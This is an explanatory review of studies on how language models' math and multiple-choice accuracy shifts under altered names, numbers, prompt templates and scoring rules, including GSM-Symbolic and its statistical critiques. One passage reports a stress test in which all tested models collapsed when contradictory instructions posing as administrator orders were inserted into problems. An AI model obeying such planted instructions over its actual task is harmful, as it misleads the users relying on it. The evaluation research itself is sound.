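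### How GSM-Symbolic generated its problems

Apple's *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), the best-known study of this kind, turned 100 problems from the GSM8K test set into symbolic templates. These templates varied the problem itself, while the prompt template around it stayed the same. For each problem, annotators marked the names and numbers that could vary, listed the permitted values and added conditions, such as divisibility, to keep the answer a whole number.

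Mondorf, Bell and colleagues (2026), in *LPDS*, reprint one of these templates. It asks how long a cook will take to peel and sauté a given number of shrimps, based on the peeling rate per minute, the batch size and the sautéing time per batch. The total number of shrimps must be divisible by both the peeling rate and the batch size. The listed ranges still allow about 2,100 combinations of numbers, not counting changes to the name or food.

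Mirzadeh and colleagues generated 50 versions of a problem from each of 100 templates. They arranged the resulting 5,000 problems in 50 sets, each containing one version from every template. Software checked that no original value was left in a template, that the original values met the conditions, and that the formula reproduced the original answer. The researchers then read ten random versions from each template. They also reviewed any problem that fewer than two models had solved.

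The study covered 21 open-weight models with 2 to 27 billion parameters and four models from OpenAI. Every prompt contained eight solved examples with step-by-step reasoning. The open-weight models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so chance should have played little part in their answers. OpenAI's o1 models did not allow this setting, and their replies to the same prompt varied.

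### The scores from 2024

These are accuracies in percent for five of the models. All five are now old, and the figures are of historical interest only.

| Model | 100 originals | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 | 53.0 | 41.4 | 23.3 | 8.9 | 11.2 |
| Phi-3-mini | 85.0 | 80.7 | 63.4 | 37.5 | 18.0 |
| Gemma2-9b-it | 87.0 | 79.1 | 68.1 | 41.8 | 22.3 |
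| GPT-4o | 95.0 | 94.9 | 93.9 | 88.0 | 63.1 |
| o1-preview | 96.0 | 92.7 | 95.4 | 94.0 | 77.4 |

In a separate experiment, Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names or only the numbers. With new names, a model's accuracy varied from set to set, but its score on the original problems was fairly close to the middle of the range. With new numbers, average accuracy fell further and scores varied more between sets. Only the names-only condition is a true invariance test, and it changed some answers but reduced overall accuracy little.

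The added clauses make the problems longer and harder. In one example, a phone call costs $0.60 a minute for the first 10 minutes and $0.50 a minute after that, so an hour costs $31. A further reduction to $0.30 a minute after 25 minutes lowers the cost to $24, and a 25% discount on bills over $10 lowers it to $18. Gemma2-9b-it's accuracy fell from 79.1% to 68.1% and then to 41.8% as such clauses were added.

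Mirzadeh and colleagues point out that accuracy fell faster and faster while the number of steps rose at a steady rate, and they take this as a sign of pattern matching. This is weak evidence, because any solver that sometimes makes mistakes will make more of them on longer problems, and the added clauses were probably not equally difficult. The discount, for example, requires checking whether the bill exceeds $10 as well as doing another calculation. Mirzadeh and colleagues themselves note that one clause does not always correspond to one step.

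### Clauses that should make no difference

The irrelevant clauses produced the largest drops. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are smaller than average. He has 44 + 58 + 88 = 190 kiwis. Both o1-mini and Llama3-8B subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

These problems also had new names and numbers, so the fair comparison is with the third column of the table rather than the second. By that comparison, the irrelevant clause lowered Phi-3-mini's score by 62.7 points, GPT-4o's by 31.8 and o1-preview's by 15.3. Mirzadeh and colleagues also tried putting eight solved versions of the same problem, without the extra clause, in the prompt. The main models they tested scored about the same as before, but some weaker models improved considerably.

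The kiwi problem is a valid invariance test because nobody would think that a small kiwi doesn't count. Other problems in the set are less clear. One asks how much more 10 loaves at $9 cost than 10 muffins at $3, "if we plan to donate" three loaves and two muffins. The intended answer is $60, but the two o1 models left out the donated food and answered $39. Read literally, the question makes that answer wrong, but the "if" suggests that the donation matters. Mirzadeh and colleagues report no results from people on these problems, so we don't know how much human accuracy would drop too.

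From these results, they hypothesized that current language models are not capable of genuine logical reasoning and instead reproduce reasoning steps from their training data. They also saw the lower scores on new versions of the problems as a possible sign of contamination. The kiwi errors show that irrelevant content can determine an answer, but the general conclusion about reasoning needs much more evidence, particularly since o1-preview still solved 77.4% of the problems with irrelevant clauses.

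### The first statistical dispute

The claim about contamination depends on a comparison with only 100 original problems, each answered once. For a model that gets 87 of them right, the standard error is

√(0.87 × 0.13 / 100) ≈ 0.034,

or 3.4 percentage points. Another hundred problems of the same kind could easily have given it a score of 82% or 92%.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested whether the average of the 50 new scores differed from the original score, which they treated as a fixed number without error. Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected and argued for a two-sample test that allows for error in both the average and the original score. In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues concede that their results are not statistically significant under the assumptions of that test, which they reject.

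They argue that someone who understands a problem will solve it whatever the people in it are called, and someone who doesn't will always fail, so it makes no sense to model each answer as a toss of a weighted coin. They show that Gemma2-9b did not behave this way, because it failed some renamed versions of problems it had solved in the original.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. A single reproducible change from a right answer to a wrong one, or the reverse, is enough to show that names can affect a model's answers, and Mirzadeh and colleagues have shown such changes. But we can't establish that new versions are harder on average than the originals without knowing how precise the original score is. The contamination claim depends on the new versions being harder on average, so Ivanova and colleagues are right about the evidence it requires.

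The spread between the 50 sets is also no wider than chance could produce. If a model solved each of 100 problems independently with a probability of 79.1%, its scores would have a standard deviation of about 4.1 points. Gemma2-9b's scores had a standard deviation of 3.0. Its best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart, and 50 scores with a standard deviation of 3.0 typically span about 13 points.

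### The re-evaluation of 2026

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, ran 20 of the open-weight models again on the same problems and analyzed the answers with a mixed model. Its basic form is

log[p / (1 − p)] = β₀ + β₁ · Variant + uₜ,

where p is the probability of a correct answer, and Variant is 0 for an original problem and 1 for a new version. The last term, uₜ, is a random intercept that gives each template t its own level of difficulty. If a model finds the original shrimp problem hard, it will probably find the 50 new versions hard as well, and uₜ accounts for this. Without it, the analysis would treat 5,000 answers as 5,000 independent pieces of evidence, although they come from only 100 problems.

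The exponential of the coefficient β₁ is an odds ratio comparing correct answers on new versions with those on originals, where 1 means no effect. Phi-2's odds ratio was 0.23, so its odds of answering correctly were about a quarter as high on a new version.

Długosz and colleagues used a bootstrap to see how much the estimates depended on the particular 100 problems. For each language model, they drew 100 templates at random with replacement, kept all versions of each template together, and refitted the statistical model, repeating this 2,000 times. The p-value is twice the share of estimates that fell on the less common side of zero.

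Eight of the 20 models showed a statistically significant drop, and none showed a significant rise. After a correction for testing 20 models at once, only phi-2's drop, from 60.0% to 39.7%, was still significant. Długosz and colleagues conclude that the effect is much less common than the original study implied.

The other 12 models may also have been affected. Accuracy was lower on the new versions for 19 of the 20 models, and the average drop across all 20 was 5.3 points. Llama-3-8B-Instruct's 7.1-point drop was not statistically significant (p = 0.078), although Mathstral-7B's slightly smaller drop of 6.9 points was (p = 0.042). For the largest model, gemma-2-27b-it, the 95% interval for the odds ratio runs from 0.14 to 1.81, so 100 original problems are too few to tell whether the new versions had a very large harmful effect, had no effect, or led to some improvement.

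Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, which is hard to explain as separate coincidences. But all the models answered the same problems, so if the originals happened to be easier than the new versions, nearly every model would score lower on the new ones, whatever caused its errors. The results also don't directly measure current systems, since all 20 models have fewer than 30 billion parameters and date from the time of the original study or earlier.

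The rerun also casts doubt on some of the 2024 scores. Five base models originally had exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new problems as their instruction-tuned versions. Both versions of Gemma-7b, for example, scored 25.6% with a standard deviation of 3.25. Two models with different training are very unlikely to match this closely, so one result has probably been entered twice. The base version of Gemma-7b also had the largest drop in the 2024 results, from 50.0% to 25.6%, whereas Długosz and colleagues measured a change from 48.0% to 47.7%. They suggest that different model versions or small differences in the prompts caused such discrepancies, but for this model an error in the original table seems more likely.

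### The effect of larger numbers

The new problems also contain larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues compared the integers in the two sets of questions with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. The gap was D = 0.12, which means that at the value where the distributions differ most, the share of integers at or below that value is 12 percentage points lower in the new problems.

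They then scored the numbers in every question with γ, the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all integers written in digits. The original pens problem has γ = log 4 + log 6 + log 5 ≈ 2.08. With 7, 8 and 9 it is 2.70, and with 38, 46 and 27 it is 4.67. The score is only a rough guide to difficulty, because it leaves out fractions and doesn't depend on the operation. For example, γ is the same for adding 38 and 46 as for multiplying them, which is harder.

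When Długosz and colleagues added number size (γ) to the mixed model, larger numbers predicted lower accuracy in four of the eight affected language models under the original prompt. The difference in accuracy between the original problems and their new versions was no longer significant in four of the eight, including three of the same models. The researchers attribute these cases to large numbers.

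That is too strong if it means that nothing else contributed. Phi-3.5-mini's odds ratio rose from 0.33 to 0.59 once the analysis allowed for large numbers, so the numbers may explain a good part of its drop. Gemma-2b's odds ratio rose only from 0.42 to 0.49, though its p-value went from 0.030 to 0.081, crossing the usual 0.05 threshold.

Mirzadeh and colleagues had anticipated the objection. They acknowledged that their problems had more three-digit answers than GSM8K but argued that the models could handle such numbers. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's replies were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the new problems. This small difference grows over a solution with several equations. If a solution has four equations and errors are independent, the chance that all four are correct falls from 95.7% to 93.4%. This would account for about 2 of the 7.9 points that the model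 lost.

Długosz and colleagues say their test contradicts Mirzadeh and colleagues' statement that the range of numbers "does not increase significantly." The contradiction is less direct than it appears, because Mirzadeh and colleagues meant the number of digits in the final answers, while the test concerned the integers in the questions. An evaluator can avoid the problem by choosing replacement numbers of similar size, or by changing only the names.

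### Five ways of asking for the solution

The eight affected models then received the problems in four more prompt formats, a simple and a structured version each of wording and code. The wording formats asked for solutions in ordinary language, and the structured one had headings for the given quantities, the quantity to find and the solution. The code formats asked for a short Python program, so that the computer did the arithmetic. The accuracies below are percentages, first on the original problems and then on the new versions.

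| Model | Original prompt | Simple wording | Structured wording | Simple code | Structured code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0 → 39.7 | 45.0 → 37.0 | 63.0 → 46.0 | 63.0 → 66.6 | 66.0 → 63.8 |
| gemma-2b | 19.0 → 12.0 | 21.0 → 10.9 | 12.0 → 14.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 16.0 → 13.4 |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0 → 47.4 | 21.0 → 16.6 | 16.0 → 13.2 | 48.0 → 55.1 | 49.0 → 49.9 |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0 → 61.1 | 67.0 → 61.5 | 72.0 → 71.2 | 68.0 → 65.8 | 68.0 → 67.9 |

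For five of the eight models, including Llama-3-8B and gemma-2-9b, the drop was not significant in any of the four new formats. Długosz and colleagues then propose a different weakness for each of several models.

Phi-2 is the most convincing case. It was less accurate on the new versions in all three formats that used ordinary language, but about equally accurate on the original and new versions when Python did the calculations. This pattern fits a model that can set up the problem but makes mistakes in the arithmetic.

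For gemma-2b, they suggest that the model has trouble tracking which number belongs to which object, because the drop disappeared when the format listed the quantities separately. But the format raised accuracy on the new versions only from 10.9% to 14.5%, while accuracy on the originals fell from 21% to 12%. The drop therefore disappeared mostly because the model got worse at the original problems.

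Llama-3-8B did badly on both sets when it had to use the new wording formats, and often gave no answer at all. Długosz and colleagues compare this to dual-task interference in psychology, in which people perform worse when they do two things at once. The format affected this model's performance far more than the change of names and numbers did.

They attribute the original drop in gemma-2-9b and Mathstral-7B to patterns learned in training, mainly because they found no other explanation. However, gemma-2-9b still lost 5.5 points in the simple wording format, compared with 7.9 with the original prompt. Only the larger drop is statistically significant, but the difference between the two is small.

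The choice of models may also have made the new formats look more effective than they were, because only models with a significant drop in the first test took part in the second. Some of those drops will have been large partly by chance, and would tend to be smaller on any further test. Długosz and colleagues present the profiles as hypotheses, and say that confirming them would require examining what happens inside the models.

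### Searching for the versions a model gets wrong

Fifty random versions of a problem can easily miss the few that are difficult for a model, so Mondorf and colleagues search for the difficult versions. They collect a model's correct replies to some versions, then measure how far its reply to another version departs from them, assuming that an unusual reply is more likely to be wrong.

One of their measures counts the tokens that would have to change to turn the reply into the most similar correct one. The other, the Mahalanobis distance, measures how far the model's average internal state during the reply is from its states during the correct replies, adjusted for how much those states vary. For Llama-3.1-8B on GSM-Symbolic problems, the Mahalanobis distance was higher for a wrong reply than for a right one in 80% of comparisons. Perplexity, which reflects how improbable the reply is under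 the model's own predictions, was higher for the wrong reply in only 44%, slightly worse than guessing.

The search changes one name or number at a time and keeps the versions that get the most unusual replies. The versions it found lowered accuracy up to five times as much as random ones did. Mondorf and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 and 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Phi-4 models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, and included problems from finance and engineering.

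Random samples can therefore make a model look more robust than it is in the worst case. The result does not establish how often users would encounter such failures, since hardly anyone chooses the numbers in a question to confuse the model. The search can change numbers as well as names, so some of the difficult versions may involve harder arithmetic. Replies at moderate distances typically contained small calculation errors, while those at large distances often contained serious errors from the start.

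### Increasing the strength of a change

*Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations* (Golsefid, 2026) instead applies the same kinds of change at five levels of strength, producing 4,473 altered versions of the 100 GSM8K problems behind GSM-Symbolic. Six kinds of change keep the answer the same: paraphrases, typing errors, layout changes, irrelevant sentences, extra background, and contradictory instructions. A seventh makes the problem impossible to answer, so the correct response is to point that out.

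For each kind of change, the study reports a collapse point, the lowest level of that change at which accuracy falls below 80% of the model's score on the unaltered problems. For a model that starts at 95%, the threshold is 76%. Golsefid tested o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4o mini and the small open-weight model Phi-4-mini. The stronger models stayed accurate under paraphrases and other surface changes. GPT-4o mini failed with irrelevant or excessive context that Gemini 2.5 Flash handled easily. All four models collapsed under contradictory instructions.

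That last result differs in kind from an error on a paraphrase. The strongest contradictory instructions were worded as orders from an administrator, and a model that obeyed one may have understood the arithmetic. If so, the model would still be unreliable, but its error would come from following the wrong instruction.

The level of most changes depends on how many characters differ from the original text. This is easy to reproduce but is a poor measure of how much the meaning changes. For example, changing 4, 6 and 5 to 7, 8 and 9 in the pens problem would score only about 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1. Golsefid avoids the most serious cases of this problem by requiring the original numbers to stay in place and having a language model check the meaning.

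*GSM-Identity* (Negi, Puccetti and Esuli, 2026) uses equivalence transformations to make existing problems more complex, and compares models with people. Math-specialized models kept most of their accuracy on the altered problems, while general-purpose models lost a good deal. Models with around 7 billion parameters did about as well as people, and those with more than 70 billion were both more accurate than people and less affected by the changes. Negi and colleagues see the benchmark as a way to distinguish reasoning from memorization. The human results weaken the case for treating a drop in accuracy alone as evidence of memorization, because people who had never seen the original problems could also find the more complex versions harder.

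### Reasoning in words and in code

If arithmetic slips cause part of the drop, letting a computer do the calculations should reduce it. Earlier results on GSM-Plus, a 2024 benchmark by Li and colleagues with eight kinds of altered GSM8K problems, support this only in part. According to the summary in *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (Kutakh, 2026), models that wrote programs lost 11.8% when the numbers changed, while models that reasoned in words lost 14.0%. But running a program doesn't correct a needless subtraction written into it, and when irrelevant information was added, the models that wrote programs lost more, 40.6% to 43.9% against 31.8% to 39.4%.

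Kutakh tested Claude Haiku 4.5, a small commercial model from Anthropic, on 1,000 pairs of original and new problems from GSM-Symbolic. The model solved them in words, with a single program, or with a series of short programs whose results it received along the way.

| Method | Originals | New versions | Right to wrong | Wrong to right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Words | 97.9% | 96.6% | 18 | 5 |
| One program | 97.2% | 95.5% | 31 | 14 |
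| Series of programs | 96.4% | 95.0% | 25 | 11 |

The drops of 1.3 to 1.7 points are much smaller than most of those from 2024. *GSM-SEM* (2026) likewise notes that most earlier studies used older or smaller models, and that the few newer models tested showed smaller declines. But small drops on grade-school arithmetic, where a model may solve nearly every problem, don't guarantee the same stability on harder problems.

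With one program, 45 of the 1,000 pairs changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right, although accuracy fell by only 1.7 points. Reasoning in words had the fewest such changes, but the difference between the three methods was not significant (p = 0.096).

Even that p-value treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, although they come from only 100 original problems. On one problem, about someone who buys corn and cannoli, both program-based methods solved the original almost every time but failed on 9 of 11 new versions. That problem could account for up to 9 of the 31 changes from right to wrong with one program. On another, about a man who writes letters to pen pals, the series of programs got the original wrong every time but solved five of the eight new versions, which supplied five of its 11 changes from wrong to right. A mixed model with a random intercept for each template would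 have accounted for this grouping.

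## Changing the instruction template and scoring the replies

A template test deliberately changes the text around a question while keeping the question the same. In Długosz and colleagues' tests, discussed earlier, Llama-3-8B lost far more accuracy from new prompt formats than from new names and numbers. But a new template often changes the form of the reply too, and a scoring rule written for the old form may score the new one incorrectly. If the score changes, the evaluator has to work out whether the model or the scorer caused it.

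### What can vary without changing the task

| Part of the template | Possible versions | What the evaluator has to check |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction | "Choose the correct answer" or "Select the best option" | It still asks for one answer |
| Separators | Colons, brackets, line breaks | The question and options remain distinct |
| Option labels | A to D, or 1 to 4 | The scorer accepts both sets |
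| Option order | Any order | The scorer compares the text of the options |
| Chat markers | Present or absent around the user's and model's turns | The markers are the ones the model learned in training |
| Reply format | A single letter, or "The answer is C" | The scorer reads both |

Worked examples don't belong in this table, because they show the model what a reply should look like but may also show it how to solve this type of problem. Asking the model to reason step by step also changes the task, because the model then writes intermediate results that it can use in its final answer. Many models do better with such help, so a change in accuracy isn't a sign that they ignore the question.

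Published sets of templates sometimes mix the two. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) audited 15 open-weight models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on five benchmarks, using five prompt variants that they describe as keeping the underlying task fixed. The variants for multiple-choice reasoning questions are below, with an assessment of whether they do keep it fixed.

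| Variant | What the prompt contains | Same task? |
|---|---|---|
| Surface paraphrase (the baseline) | A plain instruction, the question, and a request for only the letter | Yes |
| Instruction reorder | "Choose the correct answer" and the list of labels, then the question and "Correct answer letter:" | Yes |
| Implicit framing | The question, then "The answer is:" | Yes, though the model has to infer that it should give a letter |
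| Three examples | Three solved questions before the new one | No, the examples add information |
| Format change | A request to think step by step and put the letter on the last line | No, the model reasons before it answers |

Karmakar and Chatterjee measure a model's spread, its highest accuracy minus its lowest across the variants. They exclude the format change from this calculation but include the worked examples. On ARC-Challenge, the spread was 4.6 points for Phi-4-mini and 37.0 points for Gemma-3-4B. Some of Gemma's spread may come from the examples rather than the wording.

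The largest spread on that benchmark, 56.8 points, belonged to a small DeepSeek model trained to reason at length. The evaluators allowed only 32 tokens for these replies, so a model that starts by reasoning would often run out before answering. Its spread probably depends mostly on how often each template made it answer immediately. Across ten models, the correlation between model size and spread ranged from −0.24 to 0.47 depending on the benchmark, and none was statistically significant.

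Comparisons between templates can easily confuse the effect of reasoning with the effect of reply format. In *Unified Deployment-Aware Evaluation of Open Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the original prompts for ARC-Challenge required only an answer, even in the conditions named after step-by-step reasoning. A separate test on 500 examples let four model configurations reason briefly, provided they ended with a line giving the answer's letter. Accuracy under strict scoring rose substantially. The reasoning and the clearly marked final line may each have helped, and the study attributes the prompt sensitivity to both. An evaluator who wants to test wording alone should request reasoning in every template or in none.

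### Labels and order of the options

Changing the option labels and changing the option order are different tests, and combining them makes a failure harder to explain. If the options of the MMLU fallacy item are relabeled from A–D to 1–4, "appeal to ignorance" stays in first place and only its label changes. If the options are reordered, it may move to C, and a model that still chooses A has followed the position instead of the content.

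Four options have 24 possible orders, but four rotations are enough to expose a model that always chooses B. They put the correct answer in each position exactly once, so the model will be right in only one of them. The evaluator also has to update the labels in an option like "Both A and B" after each rotation and keep "none of the above" at the end.

An unbalanced answer order can ruin a benchmark without anyone noticing. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) report withdrawing an earlier version of their benchmark for judges, which are language models that grade text. They withdrew it after review, partly because the correct candidate always came first in comparisons of two texts, so a judge that always answered "A" got a perfect score on them. The new version presents every pair in both orders, so such a judge scores 50%.

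### Sampling templates

An evaluator can build a set of templates by listing acceptable versions of each part and combining them at random. For example, four instructions, three label styles, three separators and two closing phrases give 4 × 3 × 3 × 2 = 72 templates. The evaluator can draw 12 of these before running any model, replace combinations that read badly, and use the same 12 for every model. A model's average score across the 12 estimates how well it does under a typical template from the list, and the standard deviation indicates how much its score varies with the template.

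Reporting only the best and worst templates is less informative, because the gap between their scores grows with the number of templates tried. If scores follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, the expected gap is about 2.3σ for 5 templates, 3.3σ for 12 and 5.0σ for 100. A study with 100 templates would therefore report a gap about 50% larger than a study with 12 would for the same model and benchmark.

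Comparing models on the single best template is likely to favor some of them, because the best template often differs between models. In *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, two models had the same best template on only about 30% of datasets and the same worst template on about 43%.

A language model can write the alternative instructions, but somebody has to check them. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-3.5 Turbo to produce more than 200 instructions per task. One method was to rephrase the original instruction, and others had the model describe the task before writing instructions for it. A human annotator accepted 90% of the instructions for LMENTRY, a set of simple language tasks, and 84% of those for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder ones. The check is worth the effort because a faulty template affects every question asked with it, not just one item as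 a faulty paraphrase does.

How to summarize the scores depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Mizrahi and colleagues point out that someone building a product can choose the template and may care only about a model's best result, while someone developing a model may care about its stability. On LMENTRY, the LLaMA-based models did about as well as those based on T5, an older Google model, under the best instructions, but they did worse on average because many instructions gave them poor results.

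### The large differences reported in 2023 and 2024

Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) drew wide attention to the problem with *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They changed only the formatting of prompts that contained worked examples, and found that LLaMA-2-13B's accuracy differed by up to 76 percentage points. The sensitivity remained with larger models, more examples and instruction tuning. How well a format worked on one model correlated only weakly with how well it worked on another. The 76-point gap was the largest they found, and the model is now old, so the figure doesn't represent the effect of a typical format change or the sensitivity of current models.

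Mizrahi and colleagues asked whether such differences also change which model comes out ahead. They ran 20 models on 39 tasks, about 6.5 million model replies in all, and measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's W. For m templates that each rank n models,

W = 12 Σᵢ (Rᵢ − R̄)² / [m²(n³ − n)],

where Rᵢ is the sum of model i's ranks across the templates and R̄ is the average of these sums. Suppose two templates rank three models. If they agree completely, the sums are 2, 4 and 6 and W is 1. If one ranking reverses the other, all three sums are 4 and W is 0.

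W was between 0.27 and 0.54 on the ten LMENTRY tasks, and between 0.63 and 0.87 on the 15 BIG-bench Hard tasks. The choice of instruction had a statistically significant effect on performance on 21 of the 25 tasks. On one LMENTRY task about words that sound alike, GPT-3.5 Turbo was the best of four OpenAI models under one instruction and the worst under another with the same meaning.

The scoring may have contributed to this. For the BIG-bench tasks, a reply counted as correct only if it matched the expected text exactly, which Mizrahi and colleagues call somewhat strict but fair. But if a model writes "(B)" under one instruction and "The answer is (B)" under another, exact matching can count only the first as correct. For BIG-bench Hard, they added an example of the expected reply format to every template, which may be one reason the rankings there agreed better. They also used fewer models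 and different tasks, so the comparison can't show whether the scoring was responsible.

### A correct reply that the scorer misses

Suppose a model answers the fallacy item, whose correct option is A, under two templates. The first asks for only the letter, and the model replies "A." The second, from *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025), asks for a reply in the form "I have chosen option [choice]," and the model uses that form.

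The scoring rule in Karmakar and Chatterjee's audit takes the first character of the reply if it is a valid label. Otherwise, it looks for a line that consists of a label alone, and if there is none, it falls back on the first character anyway. This is what it would record:

| | First template | Second template |
|---|---|---|
| Reply | A | I have chosen option A. |
| Option the model chose | Appeal to ignorance | Appeal to ignorance |
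| First-character rule | "A," correct | "I," wrong |
| Rule that also looks for "option" and a letter | "A," correct | "A," correct |

The first-character rule produces a correctness flip even though the model gave the same answer twice. The mistake would be less obvious on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with up to ten options labeled A to J, because the rule would count a reply starting with "I" as a choice of the ninth option.

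A few unreadable replies can make a large difference to the score. Let a be the share of replies that are really correct and u the share that the scorer can't read. If unreadable replies count as wrong, and are no more or less often correct than the rest, then

measured accuracy = a(1 − u).

A model that is right 80% of the time would score 78.4% under a template with 2% unreadable replies and 60% under one with 25%. The scorer alone would cause this gap of more than 18 points. If the evaluator reports the share of unreadable replies, readers can work out a range for the model's true accuracy. In the second case, that range is 60% to 85%, assuming the scorer made no mistakes on the replies it could read.

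*More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) sorts replies into four categories that suit this test: correct, wrong, extraction failure (there is text but no usable answer) and hard failure (the request crashed, timed out or returned nothing). It counts both types of failure as incorrect when calculating accuracy, but also counts each type separately.

Karmakar and Chatterjee showed on ARC-Challenge how accuracy drops when the scorer doesn't match the prompt. Averaged over five models, accuracy was 79.6% under the four templates that didn't ask for reasoning. It fell to 14.2% when the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning but the scorer still judged replies by their first character, because typical replies began with words such as "The" or "Let." All five models scored below the 25% expected from guessing, which is a reason to suspect the scoring.

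They then repaired the scores in two ways:

- A program searched the same replies for phrases such as "the correct answer is" followed by a letter. Average accuracy rose to 75.5%.
- They added "Final answer:" to the end of each reply and had the model produce one more letter, restricted to A, B, C or D. Average accuracy rose to 80.8%.

They report that the first repair recovered 93.8% of the lost accuracy and the second recovered 102.7%. Only the first, the search, just rereads the existing replies. The second gives the model another chance to answer, which helps if its reasoning was cut off at the 256-token limit. This extra chance mattered most for Qwen-2.5-7B, which sometimes repeated a letter over and over. The search gave it 71.0%, and the extra letter gave it 89.6%.

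Both repairs required the stored replies, so Karmakar and Chatterjee recommend keeping their full text and publishing the exact scoring rule with the template.

### How often scorers fail

The failure rate depends heavily on the model and the benchmark. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a fixed pattern search found no answer in 97.6% of the ARC-Challenge replies from a EuroLLM model with 1.7 billion parameters, but it found an answer in every reply from the 9-billion-parameter version. For Llama-3 8B, the search failed on 0.1% of replies to ARC-Challenge and 25.2% of replies to GPQA, a set of difficult graduate-level science questions. A scorer checked on one model and benchmark may therefore be unsuitable for another.

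Small formatting errors can make an answer unreadable. In *ABCD* (2026), most models gave a readable answer in the expected form in over 95% of replies to MMLU-Pro. Two DeepSeek models did so in only about 70% to 80% of replies, mainly because of formatting problems such as missing spaces.

A more permissive scorer makes the opposite mistake of finding answers that aren't there. The usual MMLU-Pro scoring code can fall back on the last standalone letter from A to J anywhere in the reply. In "The passage does not settle this, so I cannot decide," that letter is the pronoun "I." *ABCD* instead passes on the whole reply when its first two patterns fail, and chooses an answer at random if the model gave none. Random choices keep the average fair to models that refuse or get cut off, but they can turn an unreadable reply into a correctness flip, so it is better for an invariance test to count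 unreadable replies in a separate category.

Numerical answers are easier to extract. *In LLM Reasoning, there is Irrationality on top of Value Misalignment* (2026) reports that its scorer failed to extract an answer from fewer than 0.1% of replies to GSM8K. The scorer looks for several standard forms and, failing those, takes the last number in the reply. This almost always yields a number, but the last number may not be the answer if the reply ends by checking the result. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, most extraction failures occurred because the model left out the box that the prompt required around the final answer. A model that omits the box has failed to follow an instruction, which may matter to users, but it may still have solved the problem correctly.

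### The argument that scoring causes most of the instability

Hua and colleagues argue that the reported sensitivity to templates comes largely from how the replies are scored. They tested four open-weight models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three commercial models from OpenAI and Google. The benchmarks were ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA (elementary science), GPQA Diamond (a subset of GPQA), NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH and SimpleQA.

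The researchers used GPT-4o to write 12 templates for the three multiple-choice benchmarks, varying the instruction, the labels and the requested form of the reply. They then compared conventional scoring with a model judge. For multiple-choice questions, conventional scoring compared the probabilities of the options, which was possible only for the four open-weight models. For NarrativeQA, it counted the words that a reply shared with the correct answer, so "Fifty years" got only half credit if the correct answer was "50 years." The judge, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and decided whether the reply matched the correct answer.

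The difference was greatest for Gemma-2-9B on ARC-Challenge. With option probabilities, its accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 percentage points. With the judge, its average accuracy was 90%, with a standard deviation of 0.5 percentage points.

The template from the worked example suggests how this could happen. It asks for a reply that begins "I have chosen option," so the most probable next word is "I." The option labels then all have small probabilities, and their ranking may have little to do with the answer the model would have written a few words later. If the ranking carried no information, the expected accuracy would be 25%, the same as guessing.

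Two further results support the argument. Replacing the judge with GPT-4o mini made little difference for the four open-weight models. The older Llama-2-7B-Chat also became much more stable when a judge scored its replies. Its standard deviation fell from 14.1 to 1.8 points, and its average rose from 37% to 56%. The improvement therefore isn't just due to newer models.

But for multiple-choice questions, the conventional method scores the probabilities of the options, while the judge scores what the model writes. A simple search of the reply for the chosen label might have removed much of the variation without a judge. The results on MATH support this. The conventional scorer there extracted the final answer and used algebra software to check whether it was equivalent to the key, and it was about as stable as the judge. The experiment is therefore good evidence against using option probabilities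 and rigid matching, but weaker evidence that evaluators need a judge.

None of the 12 multiple-choice templates changes the order of the options, so the study can't show whether a judge would remove sensitivity to order. The 12 MATH templates contain only eight different texts around the question. The rest of the variation comes from different worked examples, which add information rather than just changing the wording.

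### Stable averages and unstable questions

To check the judge, Hua and colleagues had three students hand-mark the replies to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. The replies came from Gemma-2 for the multiple-choice benchmarks and GPT-4.1 mini for the others. In the table below, the middle columns give the average rank correlation between templates, where 1 means that two templates rank the models in the same order. The last column gives the share of questions that the model got either right under every template or wrong under every template.

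| Benchmark | Rank correlation, conventional scoring | Rank correlation, judge | Same correctness under all 12 templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none available | 0.81 | 88% |

Across all six benchmarks, only 73% of the questions had replies that were all correct or all incorrect. On GPQA Diamond, correctness changed at least once for nearly half the questions. Hua and colleagues read these results as proof that templates have minimal impact on correctness, but 27% is hard to call minimal. Automatic scoring can't explain the changes, because people marked these replies.

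The small standard deviation on ARC-Challenge is compatible with this, because changes from right to wrong and from wrong to right cancel out in the average. A stable average makes a model's overall score more reliable, but it doesn't show that the answer to a particular question is independent of the template.

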